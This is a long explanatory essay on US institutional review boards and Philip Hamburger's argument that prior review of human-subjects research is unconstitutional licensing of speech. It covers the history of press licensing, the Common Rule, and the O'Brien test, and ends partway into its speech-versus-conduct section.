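# Prior Review of Research and the Charge That It Is Censorship

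## How research came to need permission, and what a review board does

Prior review of research means that a study may start only after someone has examined and approved the plan. In the United States, the best-known form is review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects at a university, hospital or other institution. Other countries have similar bodies, usually called research ethics committees. Most people who run these bodies regard them as a safeguard for patients and volunteers. A smaller group of critics, led by the legal scholar Philip Hamburger, argue that prior review is a licensing system for speech and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids it. The dispute now also bears on proposals to require companies to get permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models.

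This dispute involves two histories that were unrelated for a long time, one that began with English printers and another that began with American hospitals.

### Licensing the press

In July 1637 the Court of Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, issued its most thorough decree on printing. Nobody in England could lawfully print a book or pamphlet until a licenser had read and approved it. Judges reviewed law books, the secretaries of state reviewed history and affairs of state, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London reviewed most of the rest, while the university chancellors licensed books at Oxford and Cambridge. The Stationers' Company, the printers' guild, did much of the enforcement. Hamburger (2004), in *The New Censorship*, highlights this arrangement because it shows that even the old censorship depended on private and semi-private institutions to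 do the government's work.

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 and restored licensing under its own authority in 1643. John Milton replied in 1644 with *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet published without a license. Milton argued, largely on practical grounds, that nobody fit to judge other people's books would want so tedious a job, that bad books would circulate anyway, and that an author who thought of an improvement while the book was at the press would have to "trudge to his leave-giver" for a fresh approval. He accepted that the authorities could still burn a harmful book after it was published.

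Parliament took no notice, and licensing continued, with gaps, until 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew the statute that authorized it. Printers could still go to prison for seditious libel, but they no longer needed permission to print. In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone, from whose *Commentaries* a generation of American lawyers learned the law, defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications", a definition that still allowed punishment afterwards.

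The First Amendment, ratified in 1791, bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, but does not mention licensing. Judges and historians have argued ever since about how far its protection extends beyond Blackstone's rule, but few doubt that it extends at least that far. Hamburger reads it as a general ban on licensing the press and, presumably, speech. On his reading, government may still license conduct and products, as it does with drugs.

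Lawyers distinguish three ways the state can act against speech, and the distinctions matter a good deal in the argument over research.

*Licensing* makes it unlawful or punishable to act without first getting permission. In London in 1638, a printer who typeset a sermon before the bishop's chaplain had signed it broke the law, even if the sermon was harmless.

*Prior restraint* is a wider term that covers any government measure that stops speech before it occurs, including licensing and court injunctions. In June 1971 a federal judge ordered *The New York Times* to stop printing a secret history of the Vietnam War while the court considered the government's objections. The government had to go to court because the newspaper hadn't needed permission to begin printing.

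*Subsequent punishment* is a penalty or an award of damages imposed after something is said or published, as when a newspaper prints a false accusation and has to compensate the person it defamed.

Under licensing the speaker waits, and nobody has to prove anything to make the speaker wait.

### From hospital scandals to a federal rule

Research review grew out of medicine. The federal government began using review committees for its own scientists in the 1950s. In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, extended committee review to every grant from the Public Health Service, which paid for much of the country's medical research. To receive a grant, an institution had to promise in writing that a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review the rights and welfare of the subjects, the method of getting their consent, and the balance of risk and benefit. Institutions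 that take federal money still make such a promise and leave the decision to an internal committee.

Four months later Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He described 22 studies in which researchers had put people at risk, mostly with no sign that the subjects had knowingly agreed. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and some of the men developed rheumatic fever. In another, researchers injected live cancer cells into hospital patients. Hamburger is right that the paper strengthened the demand for IRBs. Writers often credit it with creating them, but the Surgeon General's policy came first, and Beecher did not ask for committees. He put more faith in a conscientious investigator, and he urged journals not to publish improperly obtained data.

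In July 1972 newspapers reported on the Tuskegee study. Since 1932 the Public Health Service had followed some 400 black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see what the disease did when nobody treated it. The researchers let the men believe that they were getting free medical care, and did not give them penicillin when it became generally available after the Second World War. Supporters of IRBs usually cite the study as proof that the boards are needed, and it does show what investigators could do when nobody outside was looking. But the example is less simple than it seems, because the Public Health Service ran the study itself and kept it going for six years after it began requiring prior review from its grantees. Review by insiders had also failed to stop the study in 1969, when a panel of physicians convened by the service examined it and let it continue.

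The Department of Health, Education and Welfare issued regulations on human subjects in May 1974, as part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In July, Congress passed the National Research Act, which gave IRBs a basis in statute and set up a national commission to work out the principles behind them. Separate rules followed for pregnant women and fetuses in 1975, for prisoners in 1978 and for children in 1983. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 based informed consent on respect for persons, the weighing of risks against benefits on beneficence, and the fair choice of subjects on justice. The criteria that boards apply today follow these three principles quite closely.

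The main part of the regulation is called the Common Rule. The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services (HHS), rewrote its own rules in January 1981, and an HHS background note treats that as the Common Rule's first publication. The rule became common to multiple agencies on June 18, 1991, when 15 others adopted it in identical form (Federal Register, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes it as virtually unchanged from then until 2017.

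Practice, by contrast, changed. *Ethnographers Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight* includes its author's recollection that in the mid-1990s doctoral students in Princeton's anthropology department discussed research ethics at length in their seminars but did not routinely go before a university committee. This is one person's memory of one department, but it fits the general pattern of complaint, which comes largely from scholars in the humanities and social sciences who do their research by talking to people and who became subject to a procedure created in response to doctors' misconduct.

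In January 2017 HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published a thorough revision of the rules. It aimed to protect subjects better while "reducing burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators" (Federal Register, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). The revised text is known as the 2018 Requirements, and after a postponement, institutions had to comply with it from January 21, 2019.

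### One application

Kimberly Sue, a graduate student at Harvard, proposed to interview women prisoners in Massachusetts to learn what helps women with a history of opiate addiction stay off drugs after prison. Before she could approach any of the prisoners, she needed permission from the state's public health department, its corrections department, and Harvard's IRB, the Committee on the Use of Human Subjects. The IRB gave her the most trouble. This account comes from *You can't ask that*, by Zachary Schrag, a historian and long-standing critic of these boards. It takes Sue's side and gives the board's reasons only as she understood them. She applied before the federal regulations were revised in 2018, but the provisions that matter most to a project like hers read much the same in the current text (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, as of June 2026).

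A board has authority over a project only if the project is research, which the regulation defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A dissertation on how addicted women fare after prison qualifies. Since the 2018 revision the definition has carried four exclusions. Three cover work by public bodies, namely public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and operations in support of national security. The fourth covers "scholarly and journalistic activities", such as oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism, legal research and historical scholarship, if they focus directly on the specific individuals about whom information is collected. A reporter could therefore ask one of Sue's women about her addiction and print the answers, and the Common Rule would not apply. Sue, who wanted to generalize about such women,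 would need approval to ask the same questions. Critics understandably seize on this distinction, because it depends on the purpose of the interview, while the risk to the woman may be the same in both cases.

The project must also involve a human subject, who must be a living person. The investigator must either obtain information about that person, or biological samples from them, through "intervention or interaction" and then use or analyze what was obtained, or handle private information or samples that can be traced to the person. Interaction includes communication, so a project can meet this requirement through conversation alone.

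Next comes the route, of which there are three.

Some research is *exempt*. The regulation lists eight categories, among them ordinary classroom methods, taste tests of wholesome food, some reuse of existing data, and brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults, such as having them play an online game. Interviews and surveys, which have their own category, are exempt if the investigator records the answers in a way that does not readily reveal who gave them. They are also exempt if disclosure of the answers could not reasonably expose the person to criminal or civil liability or damage her finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither condition holds, the study can still be exempt after a limited review of its privacy provisions. The regulation does not specify who decides that a study is exempt, and institutions tend not to leave the decision to the investigator. *Revised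 Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories*, a notice from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS), states that an exempt study "is still subject to some UAMS IRB oversight".

Sue could hardly have used an exemption, because answers about opiates can expose a woman to prosecution. In any case, the exemptions do not apply to research on prisoners unless the study aims at a broader population and includes prisoners only incidentally.

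The *expedited* route is for studies that appear on a list kept by HHS and carry no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to studies already approved. Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The chair of the board, or one or more experienced members, can do the review without a meeting. They may approve the study or require changes, but may not reject it.

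Everything else goes to the *full board*. It must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one who has no tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest in a project may not take part in its review. To approve a project, a majority of the members must be present, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote for it. When the subjects are prisoners, the board also needs a member who is a prisoner or can represent prisoners, and most of the other members must have no association with the prison.

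### What the board asks, and what it can demand

Section 46.111 of the regulation sets out what a board must find before it approves a study:

- The researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, by sound design and, where possible, by using procedures that the subjects would undergo anyway.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge.
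- The selection of subjects is equitable.
- The researchers will seek informed consent and document it, unless the board properly waives either step.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data for safety and for protecting privacy.
- Where subjects are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, as children and prisoners may be, the study includes additional safeguards for them.

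Under the second criterion, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The regulation gives effects on public policy as its example. Harvard's board could ask whether an interview might hurt the woman who gave it, but it was not supposed to ask whether Sue's findings might embarrass the prisons or change the state's drug laws. This limit matters a great deal to the wider dispute because, on paper, it keeps the board from judging ideas by their consequences. It also lets a board approve a study whose results would be dangerous if misused, provided the subjects are safe.

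Within these criteria, a board can approve, disapprove, or "require modifications in (to secure approval)" a study. In Sue's case, the board required modifications. According to Schrag, it wanted her to leave out anyone with a history of trauma or a current mental illness, which would have ruled out nearly all the women she hoped to interview. It worried that questions about drugs would set off cravings, and that she would advise women to end pregnancies. It wanted the women to sign consent forms written in legal language, which they turned out not to understand. It also forbade her to observe the women outside controlled places such as hospitals and jails, partly for her own safety.

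Some of these demands follow from the regulation. A board that has to minimize risk may reasonably ask about cravings, even if the former addicts, as Schrag reports, thought friends, family and familiar places were far more likely to cause them than a student's questions. Other demands are harder to find in the text. The rule requires extra safeguards for vulnerable people, but this doesn't mean excluding them. It also requires that consent information be in language the subject can understand, so a form the women could not follow arguably broke the rule it was meant to satisfy. A board can waive signatures where the signed form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main danger is a leak, as is true of many interviews about illegal drugs. The approval criteria cover only risks to subjects, not the investigator's own safety.

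Sue eventually got her approvals, but the experience left her feeling "alienated, oppositional, and isolated", and she later published an essay to warn other researchers. Her reviewers never forbade the study but told her how she could do it, a kind of control that would not show up in any count of rejected proposals.

Research on prisoners that HHS conducts or supports must meet additional rules. The advantages of taking part must not be so great, by the standards of prison life, that they cloud a prisoner's judgment of the risks. Parole boards must not take participation into account, and prisoners must be told this beforehand. The rules also limit what researchers may study. Studies of the causes and effects of incarceration may go ahead if they involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience. Research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, of which drug addiction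 is a listed example, may proceed only after the Secretary of HHS has consulted experts and published a notice. As written, the rules could put a project like Sue's in either category, depending on whether it is described as a study of prison or of addiction.

The board stays involved after it approves a study. An investigator who wants to change the plan must get the change approved first, unless it is needed to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. The author Milton described likewise had to return to the licenser with a new paragraph. Studies that went to the full board are reviewed again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. The board may observe the consent process or send someone else to, and it may suspend or end a study that departs from its terms or causes unexpected serious harm. If the board rejects a proposal, it must give written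 reasons and let the investigator respond, but no official of the institution can approve what the board has refused.

The Common Rule's sanctions are financial. Federal money may not fund human-subjects research that has not met the rule's requirements, and an agency can suspend or end its support for a project when an institution has materially failed to comply. The agency can also count the failure against the institution and the scientists in charge when they next apply for funding. The rule sets no fine or prison term for a private researcher who proceeds without approval, though some laws elsewhere do. *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws* (Chen, 2015) cites Denmark, where the penalty is a fine or up to four months in prison, and Virginia, where a violation is a misdemeanor. One of the main points in dispute is whether a rule backed only by the loss of grants counts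 as licensing.

### Changes since 2018

The exclusion for journalism and oral history still stood in June 2026. HHS amended the special rules for pregnant women, prisoners and children in October 2024, but only to fit them to the revised Common Rule. *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024), from the department's Office for Human Research Protections, calls the amendments non-substantive. The Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2022 to align its own rules for drug and device trials with the Common Rule, but had not finished doing so by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

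HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible larger change, a revision of the Common Rule that would clarify terms, exempt more low-risk research and relax the review of trivial changes to a study plan. By July 2026, the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), which the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) keeps for its members, listed the revision at the proposed-rule stage. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli science site Hayadan, noted in October that the department had stated its intention but not given the full wording of the new exemptions, so nobody could yet tell which studies would escape review or who would decide. The department conceded that some research would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the new terms differently.

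### Biosafety committees

A different body, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), reviews laboratory work with recombinant DNA and dangerous organisms. It mainly considers the risk to laboratory workers and to people outside the experiment who could be harmed by an escape and have never consented to that risk.

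## Hamburger's argument that review boards license speech

The constitutional complaint against review boards is almost as old as the federal rules. In August 1979 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed to require board approval even for studies it did not fund. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, attacked the proposal that year in a short article in the political science journal *PS*. He argued that the rules would be a prior restraint on speech and the press, and therefore censorship.

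Harvey Boulay, Richard Goldstein and Betty Zisk replied in the same journal in 1980. They read Pool as claiming an absolute right, pointed out that the courts recognize no such right, and called for "a complex balancing act". Hamburger, who recounts the exchange in *The New Censorship*, finds the reply too brief, but it did identify a weakness in Pool's argument. If courts may weigh a prior restraint against the government's reasons for it, then calling something a prior restraint doesn't settle whether it is lawful. That still depends on how good the reasons are, and protecting patients is a good reason.

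Charles McCarthy, who headed the office in charge of the rules, later recalled Pool insisting that "our four pages of fine print" would destroy the First Amendment. The department dropped the direct requirement for research it did not fund. Hamburger counts this as half a victory for Pool's side, because he thinks the government later reached the same end less directly.

Twenty-five years after Pool, Hamburger tried to put the objection in a form that balancing could not dissolve. *The New Censorship* makes six claims:

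1. The First Amendment absolutely bars laws that require a license for verbal speech or the press.
2. The federal rules on IRBs set up a system of licensing.
3. Those rules target speech and the press.
4. The government imposes the system through unconstitutional conditions on its spending and through state tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages.
5. The injuries that research causes do not justify the licensing.
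6. The licensing seriously injures researchers and their use of speech and the press.

Hamburger's constitutional case fails if the rules are not licensing, do not target speech, or do not bind anyone by force of law. It could survive without an absolute bar on licensing, because he also argues that the danger from research is too small to overcome even a presumption against licensing. It could also survive if the harm to researchers were not shown, since he holds that a law abridging speech is invalid whether or not anyone proves an injury.

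### Why Hamburger rejects "prior restraint"

Hamburger denies that he treats IRB review as a prior restraint, though summaries of his argument often say he does. Richard Epstein, a law professor and critic of the boards, called the constitutional attack on them "a garden-variety form of prior restraint". Hamburger (2007) replied in *"Ingenious Arguments" or a Serious Constitutional Problem?* that this "is exactly what my work does not do". He said the title of his second article on the subject, *Getting Permission* (2007), states its main theoretical point.

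Hamburger sees the category of prior restraint as part of the problem. On his account, the right against licensing was narrow but had no exceptions. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an injunction against a newspaper by likening the injunction to licensing, which widened the freedom of the press. But the Court allowed several exceptions, since the government might need to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. Because licensing now belonged to the same category as injunctions, the exceptions seemed to cover licensing as well.

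Hamburger wants to separate injunctions from licensing again. An injunction restrains only a particular speaker whom the government has taken to court, while a licensing law requires everyone to get permission, including the great majority who would have done no harm. He accepts that the government could forbid newspapers to publish certain troop movements, and could get an injunction against a newspaper that was about to do so. But he says it would not follow that the government could make people get permission before publishing anything about troop movements.

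Hamburger's deeper objection to licensing applies even when the licenser approves every request. Ordinarily people may do anything the law does not forbid, but under licensing they must get permission first. He thinks people who have to ask before they speak come to feel dependent on the government, which leaves them poorly placed to hold it to account.

Hamburger's absolute bar covers only the licensing of "verbal speech or the press," by which he means words, numbers and other language of the kind traditionally associated with speech or printing. He accepts that the Court has allowed licensing of parades, of broadcasting on the public airwaves and, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), of films if the censors follow strict procedures. He would presumably protect a film's soundtrack, because it consists of words.

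Chen treats the federal rule as a content-based prior restraint and objects to the excessive discretion it gives boards, which implies that the remedy is to limit that discretion. Chen thinks a reformed rule would be constitutional and could even extend to research without federal money. If Hamburger is right, that reform would leave the central defect in place, because researchers would still need permission.

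Hamburger's evidence for the absolute bar is historical. He has difficulty finding any eighteenth-century writer who thought that government interests could outweigh the freedom from licensing, and he quotes a 1907 opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes that describes the freedom in sweeping terms. He admits that modern doctrine is against him, because the Court treats licensing as only presumptively forbidden, which allows for exceptions. A judge who follows precedent over history could reject his claim for that reason alone. One of his own footnotes also raises a difficult example for his view, the Securities Act of 1933, which forbids the sale of securities until a written registration statement has taken effect. This looks a good deal like licensing a document. Hamburger leaves open whether it is constitutional and says only that it would not settle the question for research.

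### How far the boards' power reaches

A covered study may not begin until a board approves it, so boards fairly clearly license *something*. Hamburger's evidence mainly concerns how far this requirement reaches and what happens to people who ignore it.

When Hamburger wrote, review reached well beyond the studies classified as non-exempt under the rules. Federal guidance recommended that someone other than the investigator decide whether a project was exempt, so researchers had to seek approval even for an exemption. The University of Chicago had researchers register projects that used only published census data.

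The chair of a board at the University of Illinois went further, threatening to prevent publication of an essay by David Wright, who taught creative writing there. The essay was about his teaching and used invented names for his students. Part of it described his dilemma when one student submitted a piece that suggested involvement in a gang-related murder. *The Kenyon Review* had already accepted the essay when the board accused Wright of "bad research practices" for not getting the students' permission. Colleagues defended Wright, the board backed down, and the essay appeared.

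Boards impose no formal penalties, but researchers have reason to fear them. A board can halt a project and question the investigator's fitness to do any more research on human subjects. Some boards weigh an applicant's record of cooperation when they judge the next proposal. Many journals will not publish unapproved work, and boards cannot approve it retroactively. At a meeting held by Northwestern University's board, a law professor asked what would happen to someone who went ahead without approval, and was told that students could have their diplomas withheld and faculty might even lose their jobs.

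The Illinois case is better evidence about one board's attitudes than about the regulation, because the board eventually agreed that the essay did not fit the category. Some of Hamburger's other examples are out of date. He describes a history student who wants to write to women about their part in the 1964 campaign for equal voting rights. She has to submit her questions in advance, and she may not use one woman's private letters until the board approves. Since the 2018 revision, the rule has not covered historical scholarship that focuses on the specific people it describes, so she could probably start without the board's approval.

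### "Generalizable knowledge"

The claim that the rules target speech is harder to establish. On their face, the rules regulate research, and a law that regulates conduct can burden speech indirectly without violating the First Amendment. Hamburger therefore has to show that the rules single out speech. His best evidence is that they define research by its aim of producing "generalizable knowledge".

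Suppose two people ask a nurse the same questions about mistakes at a hospital. One is deciding whether her mother should have an operation there, and the other is a sociologist who studies hospitals. The nurse may run the same risk by answering either, but only the sociologist could need a board's approval, because only the sociologist is seeking a conclusion that holds beyond this hospital. Hamburger argues that generalizable knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into a general statement. The requirement therefore depends on whether the questioner is working toward such a statement, and general statements are the kind of speech most "apt to be important".

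In his later writing, Hamburger notes that the Belmont Report describes generalizable knowledge as something "expressed" in theories, principles and statements of relationships, and that boards and government committees commonly take the phrase to mean publishable results. Surgeons seem to understand the rule in much the same way. According to *The New Censorship*, they try new procedures without going to a board, and tend to seek approval only when they expect to write about the results. *Getting Permission* describes the rules as licensing speech and the press in "the pursuit of scientific knowledge", a line that Overlawyered's *A tale of research permission* (2017) quotes.

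If the definition picks people out by what they hope to say, the rule discriminates by content, and a court would have to apply a far stricter test than it applies to a safety law. This reading also undercuts the claim that the rule is a safety law, since a rule aimed at a dangerous act would apply to anyone who performed it. Hamburger argues that the government may require a license to handle monkeys or give them drugs, but may not require one only when the handler is doing modern science, just as it could not require one only for research guided by the Bible.

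He also imagines a Newspaper Review Board that must approve a reporter's questions and make sure that nobody she interviews suffers worry, stigma or financial loss. John Robertson, the law professor who had written the main legal defenses of IRBs, had in fact argued in 1982 that if the government gave newspapers grants for investigative reporting, it could require an ethics committee at each paper to approve the reporters' methods.

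Other parts of the rules also support the argument that boards license speech. A board has to judge methods and ideas because the criteria for approval include sound design and "the importance of the knowledge". The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) makes a similar complaint, and adds that the regulations give researchers no way to appeal a board's rejection. In a survey that used data from 1995, 55 percent of board members thought their decisions improved the science, and 37 percent of researchers agreed. Hamburger treats this as a poor result. It is arguably a decent one for boards accused of censorship, though he would answer that a licenser's good judgment is irrelevant in matters of speech.

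One reply to Hamburger is that an inquiry's purpose can affect how dangerous it is. In Adam Liptak's profile *Hamburger's Research Highlights First Amendment Erosions*, Harold Edgar, a colleague of Hamburger's at Columbia, says that an ordinary doctor presumptively has only the patient's interests at heart. A doctor who also wants data has another interest, and the patient may not know about it. On that view, "generalizable knowledge" identifies a conflict of interest, and the reason for the rule has nothing to do with speech. This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sociology, because sociologists never owed their research subjects a doctor's loyalty. The legal scholar James Weinstein has raised a broader objection, that much of what boards regulate is conduct.

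Hamburger concedes that knowledge can perhaps be generalizable before anyone has put it into words. But the definition of research has odd effects. When oral historians tried to escape the boards in 2003, they argued that their interviews were generally not designed to produce generalizable knowledge, which meant playing down the wider significance of their work.

### The consent form as an editing tool

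Board members often respond to the charge of censorship by saying that they mostly adjust consent forms. Hamburger replies that these forms are one of the main ways boards censor.

Hamburger says that asking for consent in medicine increases the flow of information, because the doctor has to explain a procedure that would otherwise be a battery. In an interview, asking for consent tends to reduce it, because the researcher starts by handing over a printed warning about the dangers of talking and asking for a signature. Some people decline, and those who remain may not be typical.

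The board must approve the consent form, which gives it some control over the study. Boards often write restrictions into the form, including assurances that the researcher will not disclose certain information. The researcher has then promised this to every subject, and there may be little point in asking questions whose answers can't be used. A board can also stop a study without rejecting it by requiring warnings so grim that hardly anyone signs.

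According to Hamburger, boards also edit interview questions openly. They often ask for the questions in writing, have some dropped or reworded, and then expect the researcher to keep to the script, so an interviewer who hears something unexpected can't follow it up. Boards routinely tell researchers to destroy recordings, so no one can check the transcripts later. Boards look most closely at sensitive subjects. Florida State University's application form asked whether the research area was controversial and whether the project might "generate public concern".

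Some changes to a form affect only its layout. One Midwestern board objected because a researcher had listed the risks as bullet points instead of in paragraphs. Hamburger tells the story as comedy, but it is relevant to his count of censored proposals, which does not distinguish changing the layout from removing a question.

### Grants and lawsuits

The First Amendment restrains the government, but most review board members work for universities. Hamburger connects the boards to the government by distinguishing between a purchase and a regulation. The government may attach terms to what it buys, but it may not use the terms of a grant to impose a rule that it could not enact directly.

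Hamburger offers two signs that the IRB condition is really a regulation. It covers all government-supported human-subjects research, however harmless, although a buyer who only wanted to avoid paying for dangerous experiments could have drawn it more narrowly. And to get any of this money, an institution had to adopt ethical principles for all its research on human subjects, including studies that the government did not fund. Once federal money had made IRBs the standard precaution, a university that skipped review for those studies risked looking negligent under state tort law. By 2007 he considered negligence law the most far-reaching constraint.

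Edgar doubts that this amounts to government action. He thinks a private university that sets up a board may offend First Amendment values without violating the First Amendment. A 2001 AAUP report made a similar argument about the grants, saying that scholars have no right to federal money without promising to protect their subjects. If a court agreed that researchers and their employers had simply accepted the terms of a grant, it would not need to decide whether the boards license speech.

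### Whether injuries justify the rule

Hamburger's argument about injuries is a fallback for readers who think a grave enough danger could justify licensing. In it, he tries to show that the danger from research is ordinary.

Hamburger relies on a few old surveys. A study of 2,384 research projects in the mid-1970s found that 3 percent had harmed people, 158 in all, and that most of the harm was trivial or temporary. In a 1979 survey of 270 chairs of sociology departments and review boards, fewer than 2 percent knew of a case in which a survey question had done real harm, but 25 percent of the board chairs had refused permission for a survey because its questions were sensitive. Robert Levine, a prominent defender of review boards, concluded in 1981 that being a research subject "is not particularly hazardous in general".

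These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most come from a period when boards were already reviewing research, and supporters of review would expect it to keep injuries low. Hamburger acknowledges this, and complains that advocates of IRBs showed little interest in a controlled comparison in the 1960s, when one was still possible. Levine thought it equally wrong to argue that research needs no restriction because it is generally safe. Hamburger also points out that walking and roller-blading injure far more Americans than research does, but he is comparing total injuries, which are little guide to the risk each person faces.

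The surveys are much more convincing about questionnaires than about medicine. Edgar makes this criticism in Liptak's profile, saying that Hamburger fails to separate research that could physically injure someone from research that could at worst invade their privacy. Hamburger answered that there was no evidence, "none whatsoever", that doing something as research makes it more dangerous. That might be true of a standard treatment, but it is hard to see how it could be true of an injection of live cancer cells, which nobody would have given those hospital patients except for research.

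Hamburger would address the injuries that do occur through negligence suits, careful government funding decisions, and licensing of particular dangerous acts, as long as the licensing doesn't single out researchers. To defeat this part of the argument, a defender of boards would have to show that they prevent serious harm that those measures would miss. Hamburger adds that a board today might well obstruct a scholar who tried to expose another Tuskegee, by requiring the scholar to get the doctors' consent and conceal everyone's identity. The warning is fair as applied to scholars, but newspapers broke the Tuskegee story, and the Common Rule now expressly excludes journalism.

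### The figure of 100,000

According to Hamburger, review boards do harm mostly by delaying, altering and silencing research. Social scientists commonly waited several months for approval. One Northwestern professor waited five months to record the memories of an 81-year-old woman who had fought in the Warsaw uprising, hoping that she would live long enough to be interviewed. A historian of journalism switched from contemporary subjects to the nineteenth century to avoid board review. At the University of Pittsburgh, a board investigated doctors who had published, without first getting its approval, a study of how to improve patient care. Hamburger believes that people die when medical knowledge is lost, though the article does not estimate how many.

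Hamburger's best-known number is his estimate of how often boards censor. The AAUP had reported that boards ask for changes in more than 80 percent of the proposals that need approval. He combined that figure with research on how many proposals boards review, and concluded in 2004 that boards impose changes on "at least tens of thousands" of proposals a year and probably on more than 100,000. By 2007 his estimate was "probably at a rate of at least 100,000 times a year", for which he cited *Getting Permission* and conversations with board members.

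A figure of 100,000 changed proposals a year is plausible. If boards change 80 percent of proposals, they would need to review about 125,000 to reach it. Columbia Law School's *The Threat to Academic Freedom on Campus* (2009) puts the number of boards at over 4,000, so each would review only about 31 proposals a year on average.

These changes may not all be acts of censorship. The estimate counts changes, not refusals, and the largest group concerns consent forms, where Hamburger himself says the changes are often small. He would say that a licenser who makes a small change has still altered the text, but the estimate does not measure how much research the boards distort.

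Better numbers are hard to get because boards meet in private, researchers who complain tend to ask for anonymity, and nobody can list the studies that scholars never proposed. Jack Katz, a UCLA sociologist whose protests against IRBs Hamburger quotes with approval, is more cautious. Katz (2007) writes that if the censorship is relatively hidden, it will take a program of research to support any compelling conclusion about it.

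### The exchange with Epstein

*Getting Permission* appeared in a 2007 symposium of the *Northwestern University Law Review* on censorship and IRBs. According to the *Foreword* (2007) by James Lindgren, Dennis Murashko and a colleague, the participants included medical researchers, board members, and current and former federal officials. Epstein's contribution, *Defanging IRBs*, was sympathetic on policy, as he thought the boards reached dangerously far. But he attributed the constitutional debate to "ingenious arguments", arguing that the rules bind only through grants, protect health and safety, and have only an incidental effect on speech, especially in medicine.

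Hamburger answered that boards protect health and safety mostly by controlling what researchers say and print, so the effect on speech could hardly be incidental. He also objected that, under the rules, boards treat an upsetting question as a health risk. His answer is strong for survey research but weaker for drug trials, where boards also judge doses and side effects.

In his reply, Hamburger argued that the Supreme Court's doctrine makes the boards look legitimate, and that this is a reason to reconsider the doctrine. Epstein had read him as predicting how courts would rule, which Hamburger denied. He conceded that the IRB laws were not "necessarily unconstitutional" and that his view of licensing was open to debate. He was less guarded at a panel in November 2009, where, Columbia Law School reported, he called the boards "probably the most widespread violation of the First Amendment in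 our nation's history".

Lindgren, a law professor at Northwestern, agreed and called on the courts to declare the system unconstitutional. In a blog post quoted in Reason's *Academia's Unconstitutional Restraining Order*, he was puzzled that constitutional scholars before Hamburger had paid so little attention as the system grew. Pool, a political scientist, had noticed it in 1979.

### What the argument leaves alone

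*The New Censorship* deals only with the Common Rule. It sets aside the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which require IRB review of trials directly, not as a condition of a grant. Hamburger says those rules need a slightly different analysis. He also leaves out federal rules on the privacy of medical records and state laws on IRBs. Many of the riskiest experiments on people are trials of new drugs, so even if his argument prevailed completely, much of the review that protects patients would remain, at least for the time being.

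Hamburger accepts a good deal of prior review on principle. In his view, the government may license drugs, review its own scientists' plans, choose which outside studies to fund, and decide who enters its prisons and military bases. By that reasoning, the Massachusetts corrections department could have kept Kimberly Sue out of its prisons even if Harvard's board had no right to rewrite her project.

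Hamburger's article mentions committees that review animal experiments in only one footnote, where he writes that they "can be left for another day". It does not mention biosafety committees. His reasoning about monkeys would seem to allow the government to require a permit from anyone who handles a dangerous virus, but to cast doubt on a permit that only researchers need.

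## Whether research is speech or conduct

A city can require a permit for burning leaves even though some residents might burn them as a protest. The rule is meant to control smoke, and the First Amendment has little to do with it. If review boards likewise regulate what researchers do to people, and affect what researchers say only as a side effect, Hamburger's licensing argument fails.

Research is hard to classify as speech or conduct because most projects contain both, in very different proportions. A drug trial includes conversations, injections, measurements and a published paper, while an oral history consists entirely of talk.

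The Supreme Court has given little direct guidance on whether research is speech or conduct. Steve Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, wrote that no court had directly addressed the issue, although many commentators assumed that the First Amendment obviously protected cloning, stem cell work and even bioweapons research. In 2015, Chen still described a Supreme Court ruling on the freedom of research as something for the future.

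A test case once looked likely. In November 2004 California voters created a state constitutional right to conduct stem cell research, and the state set aside $3 billion to pay for it. As Keane pointed out, no state can protect its scientists from an act of Congress, so a researcher who faced a federal ban would have needed an argument from the US Constitution. Natalie Ram recounts in *Science as Speech* (2017) that the House had already passed bans on human cloning, for research as well as reproduction, in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate took up neither. Lawyers therefore argue from cases on other subjects, the most important of which concerns a draft card.

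### The O'Brien test

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and a federal court convicted him under a law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). It held that where an act combines speech with conduct, the government may regulate the act if four conditions hold:

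- The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
- The rule furthers an important or substantial government interest.
- That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
- The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

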